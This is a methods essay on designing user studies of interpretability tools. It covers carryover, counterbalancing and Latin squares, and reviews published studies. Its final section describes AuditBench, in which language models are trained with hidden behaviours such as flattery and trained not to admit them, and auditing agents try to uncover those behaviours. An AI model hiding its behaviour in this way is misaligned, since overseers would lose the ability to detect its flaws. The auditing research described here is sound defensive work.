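|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 46 | 92 |
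| 0.25 | 35 | 58 | 92 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 74 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 82 | 92 |

With equal working time, the within-subject design has no advantage at ρ = 0 and a fourfold advantage at ρ = 0.6. Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, and it may be lower than they expect. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, calculated it for 35 software-engineering experiments with 930 participants in total. Their estimates of the typical value were all between 0.2 and 0.3. If ρ were actually 0.25, a study designed for ρ = 0.6 with 19 analysts would have only about a 55% chance of detecting the 10-point effect.

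The low values surprised Kitchenham and colleagues, because software engineers are thought to differ greatly in skill. They suggest that the participants, mostly students, may have been too similar, the tasks too simple, or the training too short for skill to make much difference. Most of the experiments were their own, so the sample may not represent the field. Interpretability researchers could still use 0.25 as a cautious planning value until they have estimates from their own studies.

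Reusing participants can also show how an effect varies from person to person. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which men and women bargained with the same sports-card dealers. In a sample of six dealers, the average quote was $10 higher for women, and three of the six quoted women more. Keeping only each dealer's first offer, as a between-subject study would, shrinks the average gap to $1.67 and hides which dealers quoted women more.

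The difference between an analyst's scores with and without a tool is less informative when scores are noisy. Suppose the tool in the example above raised every analyst's expected score by 10 points. The difference between an analyst's two scores would still have a standard deviation of about 15 points (17 × √0.8), and about a quarter of the analysts would score lower with the tool by chance. To identify people whom a tool hinders, researchers need several tasks per person in each condition.

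### Testing whether novices and experts benefit differently

Detecting a difference in tool value between novices and experts is much harder than detecting the average tool value. Suppose a between-subject study has equal numbers of both, and half of each get the tool. That makes four groups of N/4 analysts, and each group's mean has a variance of 4σ²/N. The quantity of interest is the novices' gain minus the experts' gain:

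(novices with tool − novices without) − (experts with tool − experts without)

The four variances add up to 16σ²/N, four times the variance of the average tool value. The study therefore needs four times as many analysts to detect an effect of the same size. If a tool adds 15 points for novices and 5 for experts, the average gain and the difference between the gains are both 10 points. Detecting the average gain takes about 92 analysts, but detecting the difference takes about 364. If the gains were 12.5 and 7.5 points, the average would still be 10, but detecting the 5-point difference would take about 1,450 analysts.

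The same factor of four applies to within-subject studies, where the variance rises to 8σ²(1 − ρ)/N. With ρ = 0.6, detecting the 10-point difference would take about 74 analysts instead of 19, which is still manageable. Reusing analysts may be the only practical way to study expertise, because a study with 20 or 30 analysts in separate groups provides almost no evidence about whether experts benefit more than novices.

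### What counterbalancing cancels and what it leaves

In the simplest crossover study, half of the analysts use the tool first and then the baseline, while the other half do the reverse. The standard model treats an analyst's score as a sum of four terms, plus random variation:

score = a + π + τ + λ

- a is the analyst's own level, meaning their expected score with the baseline in the first session.
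- π is the practice effect, which applies only in the second session.
- τ is the true tool value, which applies only when the analyst uses the tool.
- λ is carryover, which applies only in the second session. It equals λT after using the tool and λB after using the baseline.

Suppose the average analyst scores 60 points without the tool or practice, the tool adds 10 points, and practice adds 6. Carryover adds another 8 points to the baseline score when analysts use the tool first, perhaps because the tool taught them where to look, and 2 points to the tool score when they start with the baseline.

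| Order | First session | Second session | Tool minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, then baseline | a + τ = 70 | a + π + λT = 74 | τ − π − λT = −4 |
| Baseline, then tool | a = 60 | a + π + τ + λB = 78 | τ + π + λB = 18 |

A study in which everyone used the baseline first would estimate the tool's value at 18 points, and one with only the opposite order would conclude that the tool does harm. A counterbalanced study averages the two:

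Estimated tool value = τ + (λB − λT)/2 = 10 + (2 − 8)/2 = 7

The analyst's own level and the practice effect cancel, leaving a bias of half the difference between the two carryover effects. If both carryover effects had been 5 points, they would have cancelled too. If using the tool had instead confused analysts and lowered their later baseline scores by 4 points, the estimate would have been too high, at 13.

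Poulton and Freeman warned psychologists about this problem in 1966, calling it asymmetrical transfer. It is especially likely when participants work without any tool in the baseline condition. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the medical equivalent, in which an active drug can still be working when the patient moves on to a placebo, making the placebo look effective. A placebo taken first has no drug effect to carry over. Similarly, an analyst who has seen a tool reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut may look for shortcuts in the next model even without the tool, whereas working without a tool first probably teaches the analyst less.

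The four averages in the table (70, 74, 60 and 78) would also arise if there were no carryover, practice added 14 points, and the tool added 10 points in the first session but only 4 in the second, because practised analysts need it less. The estimate of 7 would then be the tool's correct average effect over the two sessions, not a biased estimate of 10. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, makes the general point that counterbalancing can leave a treatment's effect inseparable from changes in that effect with practice.

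### Bias against random error

In a small study, a crossover design can give a more accurate estimate than a between-subject design despite carryover bias. With 20 analysts, the crossover estimate in the example has a standard error of 3.4 points and a bias of 3, which give a typical (root-mean-square) error of 4.5. The between-subject estimate has no carryover bias, but its typical error is 7.6 points. The crossover remains more accurate on average up to about 100 analysts. With 200, its typical error is 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the between-subject design.

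In the simulated medical trials in *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*, the crossover design generally had more statistical power than separate groups. When carryover was very large, however, separate groups had more power if there were enough participants.

The crossover's confidence intervals still contain the true value less often than they should, because they account for random error but not for bias. With 20 analysts, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value of 10 in about 86% of studies. With 200 analysts, it would do so in only about 20%, because the interval would be narrow and centred on 7. The bias also reduces the chance of finding any effect, from about 84% to 54% with 20 analysts.

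### Why testing for carryover does not help

Researchers can avoid carryover by analysing only the first session. Analysts have not yet worked in the other condition, so the comparison in the example is 70 against 60, which gives the correct difference of 10. But this turns the crossover into a between-subject study, and with 20 analysts the chance of detecting the effect drops to about 26%.

Testing for carryover to decide which sessions to analyze is unsound for two reasons. Medical researchers used this two-stage procedure for years, analyzing both sessions if the test detected no carryover and only the first session if it did.

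The test for carryover is very weak. It compares the two groups' total scores over both sessions, which in the example are 144 and 138. Totals don't cancel differences in skill, so their random error is large. At the 10% significance level usual for this test, a study with 20 analysts would have only a 13% chance of detecting the 6-point difference in carryover. An 80% chance would require more than 600 analysts. Most 20-analyst studies with this bias would therefore pass the test.

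Choosing the analysis based on a carryover test also produces false positives. Suppose neither the tool nor carryover has any effect, but the group that starts with the tool happens to contain better analysts. Its total score will be higher, which looks like carryover, so the researchers will analyze only the first session. The same group also did better in that session, so the tool will look useful. With ρ = 0.6, the correlation between the comparison of totals and the comparison of first-session scores is about 0.89. Roughly 40% of the studies that switch to the first-session analysis would report a tool effect that does not exist. Over all studies, the false-positive rate would be about 8.5% instead of the intended 5%.

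Correcting the estimate for carryover does not avoid this trade-off. Adding half of the measured 6-point difference in totals to the crossover estimate of 7 gives 10. This corrected estimate always equals the first-session comparison, so it has the same large random error. With two tools and two sessions, researchers have to use what they know about the tools to decide in advance whether carryover is likely to be small. They can also publish the averages for each order and session, so that readers who disagree can calculate the other estimate.

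Software-engineering researchers face the same problem when they test programming methods on people. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016) defended crossovers because they need fewer participants and control for differences between them, but warned that many studies designed or analysed them badly. They recommend a statistical model with terms for participant, session, order and method. This model accounts well for skill and practice. The order term can reveal a difference between the groups' totals, but including it in a balanced two-session study does not change the method's estimated benefit, so it does not remove carryover bias.

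Eight years later, a review with the same main title, *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024), examined 67 crossover experiments from papers that cited the guidelines. The median experiment had 21 participants. Researchers modelled practice or fatigue in only about 36% of the experiments and carryover in two. Some had assumed that the crossover design made these effects negligible. None of the experiments followed the guidelines completely, and those in papers that don't cite the guidelines probably follow them less closely.

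### Why a break does not remove knowledge

In drug trials, researchers schedule a wash-out period, a break long enough for the first drug to leave the body before patients take the next one. Analysts do not lose what they have learned in the same way. Frattini and colleagues point out that a wash-out in software engineering would often require people to unlearn a technique. Only three of their 67 experiments had a wash-out period, and the two that reported its length used 30 minutes and one day.

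Kitchenham and colleagues argue that researchers who have taught a method well should not expect participants to forget it quickly. In a within-subject study, the better participants learn the first method, the more likely it is to help or hinder them with the second. This conflicts with the need, in any design, to train analysts thoroughly before judging a tool.

A break can reduce fatigue, but a long one creates new problems. List discusses an experiment on what people would pay to offset carbon emissions, with a follow-up survey 10 to 11 months after the original choices. By then, some participants might have become hard to reach, and public opinion might have changed. During a similar break, analysts could learn about the target model at work or from colleagues.

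In interpretability studies, changing the target model between sessions is more useful than waiting, because an analyst who has found one model's hidden behaviour cannot reuse that answer on a different model. Researchers can't erase the general lessons an analyst carries over, such as the idea of checking whether a model relies on irrelevant background details.

A new model may be easier or harder than the old one, so researchers should also vary which model comes first. With two models, this takes four groups.

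| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool on model P | Baseline on model Q |
| 2 | Baseline on model P | Tool on model Q |
| 3 | Tool on model Q | Baseline on model P |
| 4 | Baseline on model Q | Tool on model P |

The tool and the baseline each appear equally often with each model and in each session. Most of the experiments Kitchenham and colleagues analysed had four such groups.

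### Latin squares for three or more tools

Three tools have six possible orders, four have 24 and five have 120, so small studies cannot use every order. A Latin square is a smaller set of orders in which each tool appears once in each position. For tools A, B and C, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are enough. If practice improves performance by the same amount whichever tool the analyst is using, its effect cancels out when the tools are compared.

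But in these three orders, B comes directly after A twice and never directly after C. Any carryover from A therefore falls entirely on B. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to choose orders so that every tool directly follows every other tool equally often. With an even number of tools, one square is enough. An odd number takes twice as many orders, which for three tools means all six. This is a suitable set for four tools:

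| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each of the 12 possible transitions, such as A to B or D to C, occurs exactly once. The number of analysts should be a multiple of four so that each order gets the same number of people.

Williams's design works best for carryover that fades quickly. If carryover lasts for only one session and depends only on the previous tool, the bias in comparing two of the four tools is a quarter of the difference in their carryover, instead of half. For carryover effects of 8 and 2 points, that is 1.5 points instead of 3. Researchers can also estimate carryover from the transitions between tools and adjust for it. But knowledge usually lasts longer. If analysts remember what a tool taught them for the rest of the study,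 it affects every later session. Each tool comes somewhere before each other tool in half of the orders, so the bias is 3 points again.

A study is harder to plan when it must balance target models as well as tools. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha provide algorithms that construct designs for software and security experiments with any number of factors, such as tool and model, and two to five levels per factor.

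### The case for and against reusing analysts

The long-running dispute over within-subject designs is partly about which situation counts as normal. In 1973, Poulton argued that experience with one condition changes how people respond to another, and that researchers should ordinarily avoid such designs or back them up with between-subject results. Greenwald accepted that these effects are real but denied that separate groups provide a neutral standard, because people who see only one condition also adapt to it and bring experience from outside the laboratory.

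Greenwald thought researchers should choose the design that matches the conditions to which they want to apply the result. In his example, newspaper readers meet trustworthy and untrustworthy sources side by side, so a study of how persuasive the sources are should perhaps show each person both. A patient with a phobia normally receives one kind of therapy, so separate groups are more realistic. By the same reasoning, a within-subject study suits a safety team that switches between several interpretability tools, while a between-subject study better suits a company that will give its staff only one.

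Seeing both conditions can also change people's standards. List, drawing on a 2012 discussion by the economists Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, describes an earlier experiment by Gneezy about a salesman who lies about a car's condition. The lie costs the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who saw only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who judged both lies. The $250 lie may have seemed milder next to the $1,000 one. But if the 50 people who saw only one version were split evenly, each percentage represents nine people, so the gap could also be chance.

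Ratings of interpretability tools are probably vulnerable to the same contrast effect. An analyst may give a tool 4 out of 5 when it is the only one in the study and 2 out of 5 after using a better one. Both ratings can be sincere, but the second reflects a comparison with the better tool. Accuracy on tasks with known answers should be less vulnerable, although analysts who guess which tool the researchers favour may try harder with it.

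List recommends within-subject designs whenever participants don't notice the change of condition, as when a card dealer serves one more customer on a busy day. Researchers can rarely arrange this for interpretability tools, because analysts have to know which tool they are using. When participants can see what is changing, List advises great care in using these designs, since avoiding bias matters more than gaining statistical power.

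Kitchenham and colleagues consider crossovers much less risky when the way of working stays the same and only the surroundings change, such as the level of background noise. Comparing two methods is riskier because learning one can affect how people learn the other. A new interpretability tool is usually a new method, so crossover studies of these tools need care. Two versions of the same chart, or two sets of reference images for the same task, are closer to a change of surroundings.

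The choice of design also depends on how much practice the researchers want participants to have. Greenwald considers separate groups obligatory for studying how a tool performs for people with minimal practice, because anyone who has already used one tool in the study has more than that. This also applies when the outcome is what participants have learned, and the PatchLens study used separate groups. To study highly practised analysts, Greenwald would have participants practise until they stop improving and then test them under each condition in counterbalanced order. To see how a tool's value changes with practice, he suggests giving each person only one tool and testing them repeatedly.

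Another design avoids carryover from the tool while keeping part of a crossover's gain in precision. Every analyst first does a session without the tool. A randomly chosen half then get the tool for the second session, and the rest continue without it. Nobody uses the tool before the baseline, and both groups have had the same practice. Adjusting for first-session scores reduces the variance to about 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N. In the running example, this design needs about 60 analysts, compared with 92 for separate groups and 19 for a crossover. It estimates the tool's value to people who have already done the task once without it, as analysts deciding whether to adopt a new tool often have.

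## Studies in which the same analysts used several tools

The two fraud-detection experiments used the same three professional analysts, and each ran its conditions in a fixed order. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the original experiment. A year later, Amarasinghe and colleagues published a revised version and reached a different conclusion.

### The original fraud experiment

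The analysts approved or declined past payments that the merchant's fraud model had scored as uncertain. They reviewed 200 transactions with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 with each of three kinds of explanation (LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP). Jesus and colleagues chose this order so that the analysts could adapt gradually as they received more information.

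In the original experiment, the researchers selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent. In the revised experiment, 15% were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real review queue. The fourth column below shows the original accuracy recalculated for a 15% fraud rate, using the reported shares of fraud caught and of legitimate payments declined.

| What the analysts saw | Mean time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2021, recalculated for 15% fraud | Accuracy, 2022 |
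|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 59.5 s | 62.0% | 77% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 44.6 s | 51.0% | 72% | 82.2% |
| Data, score and LIME | 50.3 s | 58.6% | 80% | 83.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 43.0 s | 56.5% | 78% | 80.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 45.7 s | 59.7% | 79% | 81.9% |

In the original experiment, the score made analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 points less accurate, which left them no better than chance. The drop in accuracy was significant at the 10% level the researchers had chosen (p = 0.08). Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but this difference was not significant.

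Practice could account for some of the time saved with the score and some of the recovery in accuracy when analysts received the explanations. It is unlikely to account for the drop in accuracy between the first two stages, since practice normally helps, but tiredness or chance could have contributed to that drop.

### Why the revised experiment reached a different conclusion

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real fraud rate, let analysts escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, increased the sample to 500 transactions per condition and added the two placebo explanations. They also measured lost revenue. Missing a fraud cost three times the value of the transaction, and blocking a legitimate purchase cost 0.8 times its value on average, allowing for customers who pay another way or never return.

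The score raised accuracy in this experiment, mainly because analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. They caught about the same share of the fraud as before, so the revenue measure hardly changed. Accuracy is a poor measure at this fraud rate, because approving every payment would be about 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts achieved in any condition.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to design choices such as the fraud rate and the metric. The recalculated column partly supports this. At 15% fraud, most of the original figures are close to the revised ones, and the explanations no longer look worse than the data alone. The score is the exception, with 72% against 82%. But the original fall from 77% to 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance could explain it. The recalculation also assumes that analysts would have made the same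 decisions if fraud had been rarer.

The two experiments' findings on explanations also differ less than the later paper suggests, since neither established that explanations make these analysts more accurate. The later paper describes the original experiment as finding a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

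The analysts also had more practice when they began the revised experiment. Each had already reviewed more than 400 transactions in the original experiment, many of them with the same explanation methods. The revised experiment gave them only transactions they had not seen, so they could not rely on remembered answers, but they kept whatever they had learned about the task and the explanations.

### Whether the analysts learned to ignore explanations

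Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts learned to ignore explanations, because they took longer with TreeSHAP explanations than with the random ones they saw later. However, the reported times include a 10-minute penalty for each escalated payment, to represent the senior colleague's work. The last column shows the times without this penalty.

| Condition | Reported mean time | Payments escalated | Time without the penalty |
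|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 44 s |
| Data and score | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 38 s |
| TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 48 s |
| Random explanation | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 49 s |
| Irrelevant explanation | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 53 s |

By this calculation, the analysts themselves were no faster with the late placebo explanations than with TreeSHAP. They escalated fewer payments, perhaps because practice had made them more decisive or because they were making less effort. The penalty also accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save. Explanations still slowed the analysts down, by roughly 10 seconds for TreeSHAP.

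In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they had stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and were much faster as a result. Another checked every explanation carefully and expected to get faster once they trusted the explanations. An average over three people can easily hide such opposite responses to practice.

Neither experiment can separate the effects of the tools from the effects of practice. With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not form separate groups, so they randomly assigned transactions to conditions. This makes the transactions comparable across conditions but does not control for the order in which analysts encountered the conditions.

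Three analysts would have been enough for a better design. Each could have used the three explanation methods in a different order, set by a Latin square. The researchers could also have randomized whether each transaction came with an explanation. Analysts would then have had about the same amount of practice with and without explanations, although what they learned from one explanation could still have affected later decisions made without one.

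Amarasinghe and colleagues also propose training analysts in each condition, reviewing their performance with them and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards. The analysts get regular feedback in their jobs but received none during the experiment.

### The cost of using only first tests

Another way to deal with practice effects is to discard the data from every tool after the first, as Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) did. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* examines whether people's skills and personalities predict how well they understand a system's output. The participants were data scientists and specialists in fields such as botany and counter-terrorism.

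The study covered four systems that build machine-learning models automatically. Participants first practised on a simulated system, and the researchers then randomly assigned each of them two of the four systems to test during a scheduled week. They recruited 86 people, of whom 43 completed at least one test and 32 completed both. They analysed only each participant's first test, to eliminate learning effects.

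This left out 32 of the 75 collected tests (43%). Missing questionnaires further reduced the sample to 38 people, only two of whom had tested system D.

Using only the first tests loses the most precision in comparisons between systems. As a simplified example, suppose the 32 people who finished both tests had all used the same two systems. If people's ratings of the two systems had a correlation of 0.25, dropping the second tests would make the variance of the comparison about 2.7 times as large. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be four times as large.

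The study's main question was about differences between people, and a second rating helps answer that too. At a correlation of 0.25, the average of two ratings has about 38% less variance than a single rating. Gleaves and colleagues found that people who did better on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking reported that the output made more sense to them. The estimated effect was 0.53 with a standard error of 0.23, so the 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 1. They also used an automatic procedure to choose which predictors to keep, which tends to exaggerate the effects of those it keeps.

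The researchers could instead have used the second tests to estimate the learning effect. With 32 people and a correlation of 0.25, they would have had a good chance of detecting an average change of about 0.6 standard deviations between the first and second tests. They could have kept the first-test analysis as the main result and also reported an analysis of the full data, with a term for test number, so that readers could judge whether the safeguard was justified.

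Analyzing only each participant's first test also doesn't correct for early dropout. Half of the recruits never finished a test, and those who did may have been more patient or more skilled.

### Crossover studies of interpretability interfaces

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared a chat interface with a point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no real experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Everyone used both interfaces to answer questions about the same diabetes-prediction model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient.

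The researchers wrote two blocks of five similar questions with different values, so that participants could not reuse a remembered answer. They randomised the order of interfaces, blocks and questions, and gave a tutorial on each interface.

The paper reports accuracy only on the questions that people felt able to answer. Multiplying this accuracy by the share of questions they answered gives the share of all questions they got right. Healthcare workers got 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, while the professionals got 94% and 46%.

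The published results combine the two orders, so readers can't check for an order effect. Participants could also carry over facts about the model, since it never changed. But carryover is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. The bias is only half the difference between the two carryover effects, so they would have to differ by 60 points.

Tool familiarity is a bigger concern. Almost half of the errors with the dashboard came from two questions that required finding the right tab, selecting a patient and ranking the features. People who used the dashboard every week would presumably learn where to click. The study therefore provides strong evidence that the chat interface is better for first-time users, but weaker evidence about regular users.

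In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions of sparse autoencoder features written in ordinary English and in a compact notation for patterns, which can specify, for example, any form of "expect" followed by "to". The 24 participants, all AI experts at one company, read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Their score was the gap between the strongest activation from the three phrases and the activation from the near miss.

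Each person worked with six different features, three described in English and three in the notation. Half saw the English descriptions first. Because nobody saw the same feature in both formats, the comparison for each feature is between different people. This design prevents anyone from reusing what they had learned about a feature, but it leaves only about 12 people per feature, or six per format if they were evenly split.

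Participants did as well or better with the notation on 9 of the 12 features. If the formats were equally good, this would happen by chance about 7% of the time, and more often if some of the nine were ties. Boggust and colleagues say the study was meant to provide qualitative insight, and its examples are more informative than the count. In one example, extra detail in an English description led a participant to offer, as a near miss, a phrase that strongly activated the feature.

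*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows what can happen without counterbalancing. It introduces CALM, a type of model that gives a feature several curves for different conditions. For example, the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals can have one curve for working days and another for days off. The study compared CALM with GA²M, an existing type that shows pairs of interacting features as heatmaps.

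All 25 participants used CALM first, including for five warm-up questions on an artificial model, and then used GA²M. On the rental data, they answered 54% of questions correctly with CALM and 34% with GA²M. With two questions per method, that is 27 and 17 correct answers out of 50. Most of the gap came from one question, which 40% of participants answered correctly with CALM and 12% with GA²M.

The paper acknowledges that order and dataset complexity were not counterbalanced. The warm-up and any tiredness late in the survey favoured CALM, while participants' familiarity with the rental data by the time they saw the heatmaps favoured GA²M. These effects might roughly cancel, but there is no way to check because every participant followed the same order. Reversing the order for half of the participants would have taken little extra work in an online survey.

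| Study | Order of tools | Material for each tool | Evidence about order effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Randomised | Same model and data, new questions | Results combine both orders |
| Boggust and colleagues | Half of participants in each order | Same language model, new features | Results combine both orders |
| *Interpretability-by-Design* | New method always first | Same rental data, with a warm-up for CALM only | One order, so none is possible |

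### Orders for three or more tools

Researchers comparing three kinds of explanation can present them in all six possible orders. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) had four participants in each order, one from each of four expertise categories. This prevents a common problem in small studies, where most of the experts happen to get the same order and the effects of skill and practice are confounded.

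*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) assigned five participants to each of the six possible orders of three kinds of explanation. Each person did nine navigation tasks and switched explanations after every task, so the first kind appeared on tasks 1, 4 and 7, and the last on tasks 3, 6 and 9. The average positions of these two differ by two tasks, compared with six if each kind had been used for three tasks in a row. Rotation reduces the influence of practice on comparisons within each person, but it gives people less chance to get used to one tool.

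In *NeuroViz* (2026), each participant explored seven visualisation tools for neural networks in random order, spending 5 to 7 minutes on each in a single session. Participants had no set tasks and filled in the questionnaire only after using all seven. They then had to remember a tool they might have last used half an hour earlier, and they were rating it against six others. Random order spreads these problems fairly across the tools but doesn't remove them.

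Practice effects can appear even when researchers try to limit them. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) tested a plug-in that explains security warnings in software. The 24 participants did a warm-up without the plug-in first, and each followed one of four counterbalanced sequences, but they still worked through more warnings in the second 15-minute block than in the first.

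The paper argues that an uneven spread of security skill across the four sequences does not bias the comparison, because each person is compared with themselves. This is true of skill itself, but if beginners improve more with practice and most of them happen to use the plug-in second, the practice effect will not cancel completely.

Long breaks between tools can lead participants to drop out. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants annotated medical images with and without AI help in sessions 28 days apart. Of the 68 people enrolled, 17 did not attend the second session. The study found no statistically detectable carryover (p = 0.554), but such tests have little power, so this is only weak evidence that carryover was absent. Losing a quarter of the participants would be a particularly serious problem in a study of specialist interpretability researchers.

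### Tasks with a hidden answer

In some of the most realistic tests of interpretability tools, researchers hide something in a model and ask analysts to find it. The researchers know the correct answer, and the task resembles a real search for unknown flaws. But once an analyst has learned the answer, a second test on the same model would only measure the analyst's memory.

Retesting only the analysts who failed with the first tool does not make the comparison fair. They still do not know the answer, but they are probably less skilled than the analysts who succeeded, or have an advantage with the second tool because they have already ruled out some wrong answers.

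In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by using a large number of people. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the classifier mislabel an image when a trigger is present. For example, a smiley-face sticker made the classifier label any image a bullfrog, and a fork in the picture could make it choose the label "cicada". Nine tools generated images meant to reveal the triggers.

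Participants looked at these images and picked the trigger from eight options. Each of the nine tools had its own survey, and a tenth survey combined them all. Each survey went to a separate group of 100 people. Every group was tested on all 12 trojans, so no tool had an easier set. With any single tool, participants picked the correct trigger at most half of the time on average.

This design took 1,000 participants, which was feasible because they only had to look at some pictures to answer each question. Researchers could not recruit that many specialists to spend a day investigating each model, so they would have to reuse analysts and give them a new model for each tool.

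The targets may then differ greatly in difficulty. Four of the 12 trojans were triggered by a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and none of the tools succeeded in revealing these. If a study had tested one tool on a style trojan and another on the smiley-face trojan, the first tool would have looked useless regardless of its quality.

Even with a new target, an analyst who has just found a sticker in one model will probably look for stickers in the next. Researchers can reduce this by planting different kinds of flaw and by waiting until the end of the study to reveal the answers, but analysts who find a flaw themselves will still learn from it. (AI agents can start each run without any memory of the previous one.)

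### Crossing tools with targets

A four-group crossover pairs each tool equally often with each target, so differences in difficulty between targets cancel. In this invented example, each group has one analyst. Tool A adds 10 points compared with tool B, target X is 30 points easier than target Y, and practice adds 6 points in the second session. The four analysts differ in skill, with baseline scores of 40, 50, 30 and 45.

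| Analyst | First session | Second session | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool A on X: 80 | Tool B on Y: 46 | 34 |
| 2 | Tool B on X: 80 | Tool A on Y: 66 | −14 |
| 3 | Tool A on Y: 40 | Tool B on X: 66 | −26 |
| 4 | Tool B on Y: 45 | Tool A on X: 91 | 46 |

No analyst's own difference is close to the true value of 10, but the average of the four is exactly 10. Target difficulty adds 30 points to two of the differences and subtracts 30 from the other two, and practice cancels in the same way. A study with only analysts 1 and 4 would always use tool A on the easy target and would estimate its advantage at 40 points. (Real scores also vary randomly, so a real study would need several analysts in each row.)

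Analysts 1 and 2 alone would also give the correct average of 10, although both start with target X. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) used this simpler arrangement to test whether ChatGPT helps people find faults in requirements documents. Everyone inspected one document in the first session and another a week later. One group used ChatGPT only in the first session, and the other used it only in the second.

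This design's weakness is that the document always changes with the session. If scores rise in the second session, researchers cannot tell whether people improved or the second document was easier. If the tool helps more in that session, the reason could be the document, practice or carryover. Using all four rows lets researchers separate the effect of the document from that of practice.

Crossing tools with targets removes the average difference in difficulty between targets, but a tool may still suit some targets better than others. If tool A beats tool B by 30 points on target X and loses by 10 on target Y, its average advantage is 10 points, but that average would not reliably predict the difference on a third target. Casper and colleagues found it hard to predict which trojans a tool would succeed or fail on, and they recommend using several tools together.

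Adding analysts cannot make up for having too few targets. If a tool's advantage varies between targets with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with two targets has a standard error of at least 14 points (20/√2) when estimating the average advantage across targets in general, however many analysts take part. With 12 targets, this minimum falls to about 6 points. Each analyst could investigate only two or three of the 12, as long as the study as a whole pairs every tool with every target.

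## Studies that use AI agents as the analysts

Several recent tests of interpretability tools use investigator agents, which are language models given tools and instructed to find out what is unusual about a target model. They use agents because specialist auditors are scarce and people cannot forget a hidden behaviour once they have found it. An agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, so it can test every tool on every target.

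When the same agent starts afresh with each tool, its skill stays the same and there is no practice effect or carryover between runs. The difference in average score then estimates the tool's value for that agent, and more runs make the estimate more precise.

Even with a fresh start, an agent still has whatever its training taught it about tools and models. The researchers also remember earlier runs and can use what they learned to improve the agent's instructions.

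### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. The team then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour.

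The analyst was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that is much weaker than today's best models. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had another tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it submitted up to ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target.

Three of the tools make the target generate text in unusual ways. Text completion has it continue raw text outside the chat format, prefilling supplies the first words of its reply, and user sampling has it write the user's message. Each tool has a plain version, in which the agent writes the inputs, and a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 inputs at a time.

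| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, prefilling or user sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Results of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points from random variation between runs, so chance does not explain the best tool's 22.5-point gain on these models. How well the tool would work on other models is much less certain, because its success rate differed widely among the models tested. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained ones.

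Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four groups, though SAEs helped in individual cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, which displayed features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded text completion, which does not require access to the model's internals.

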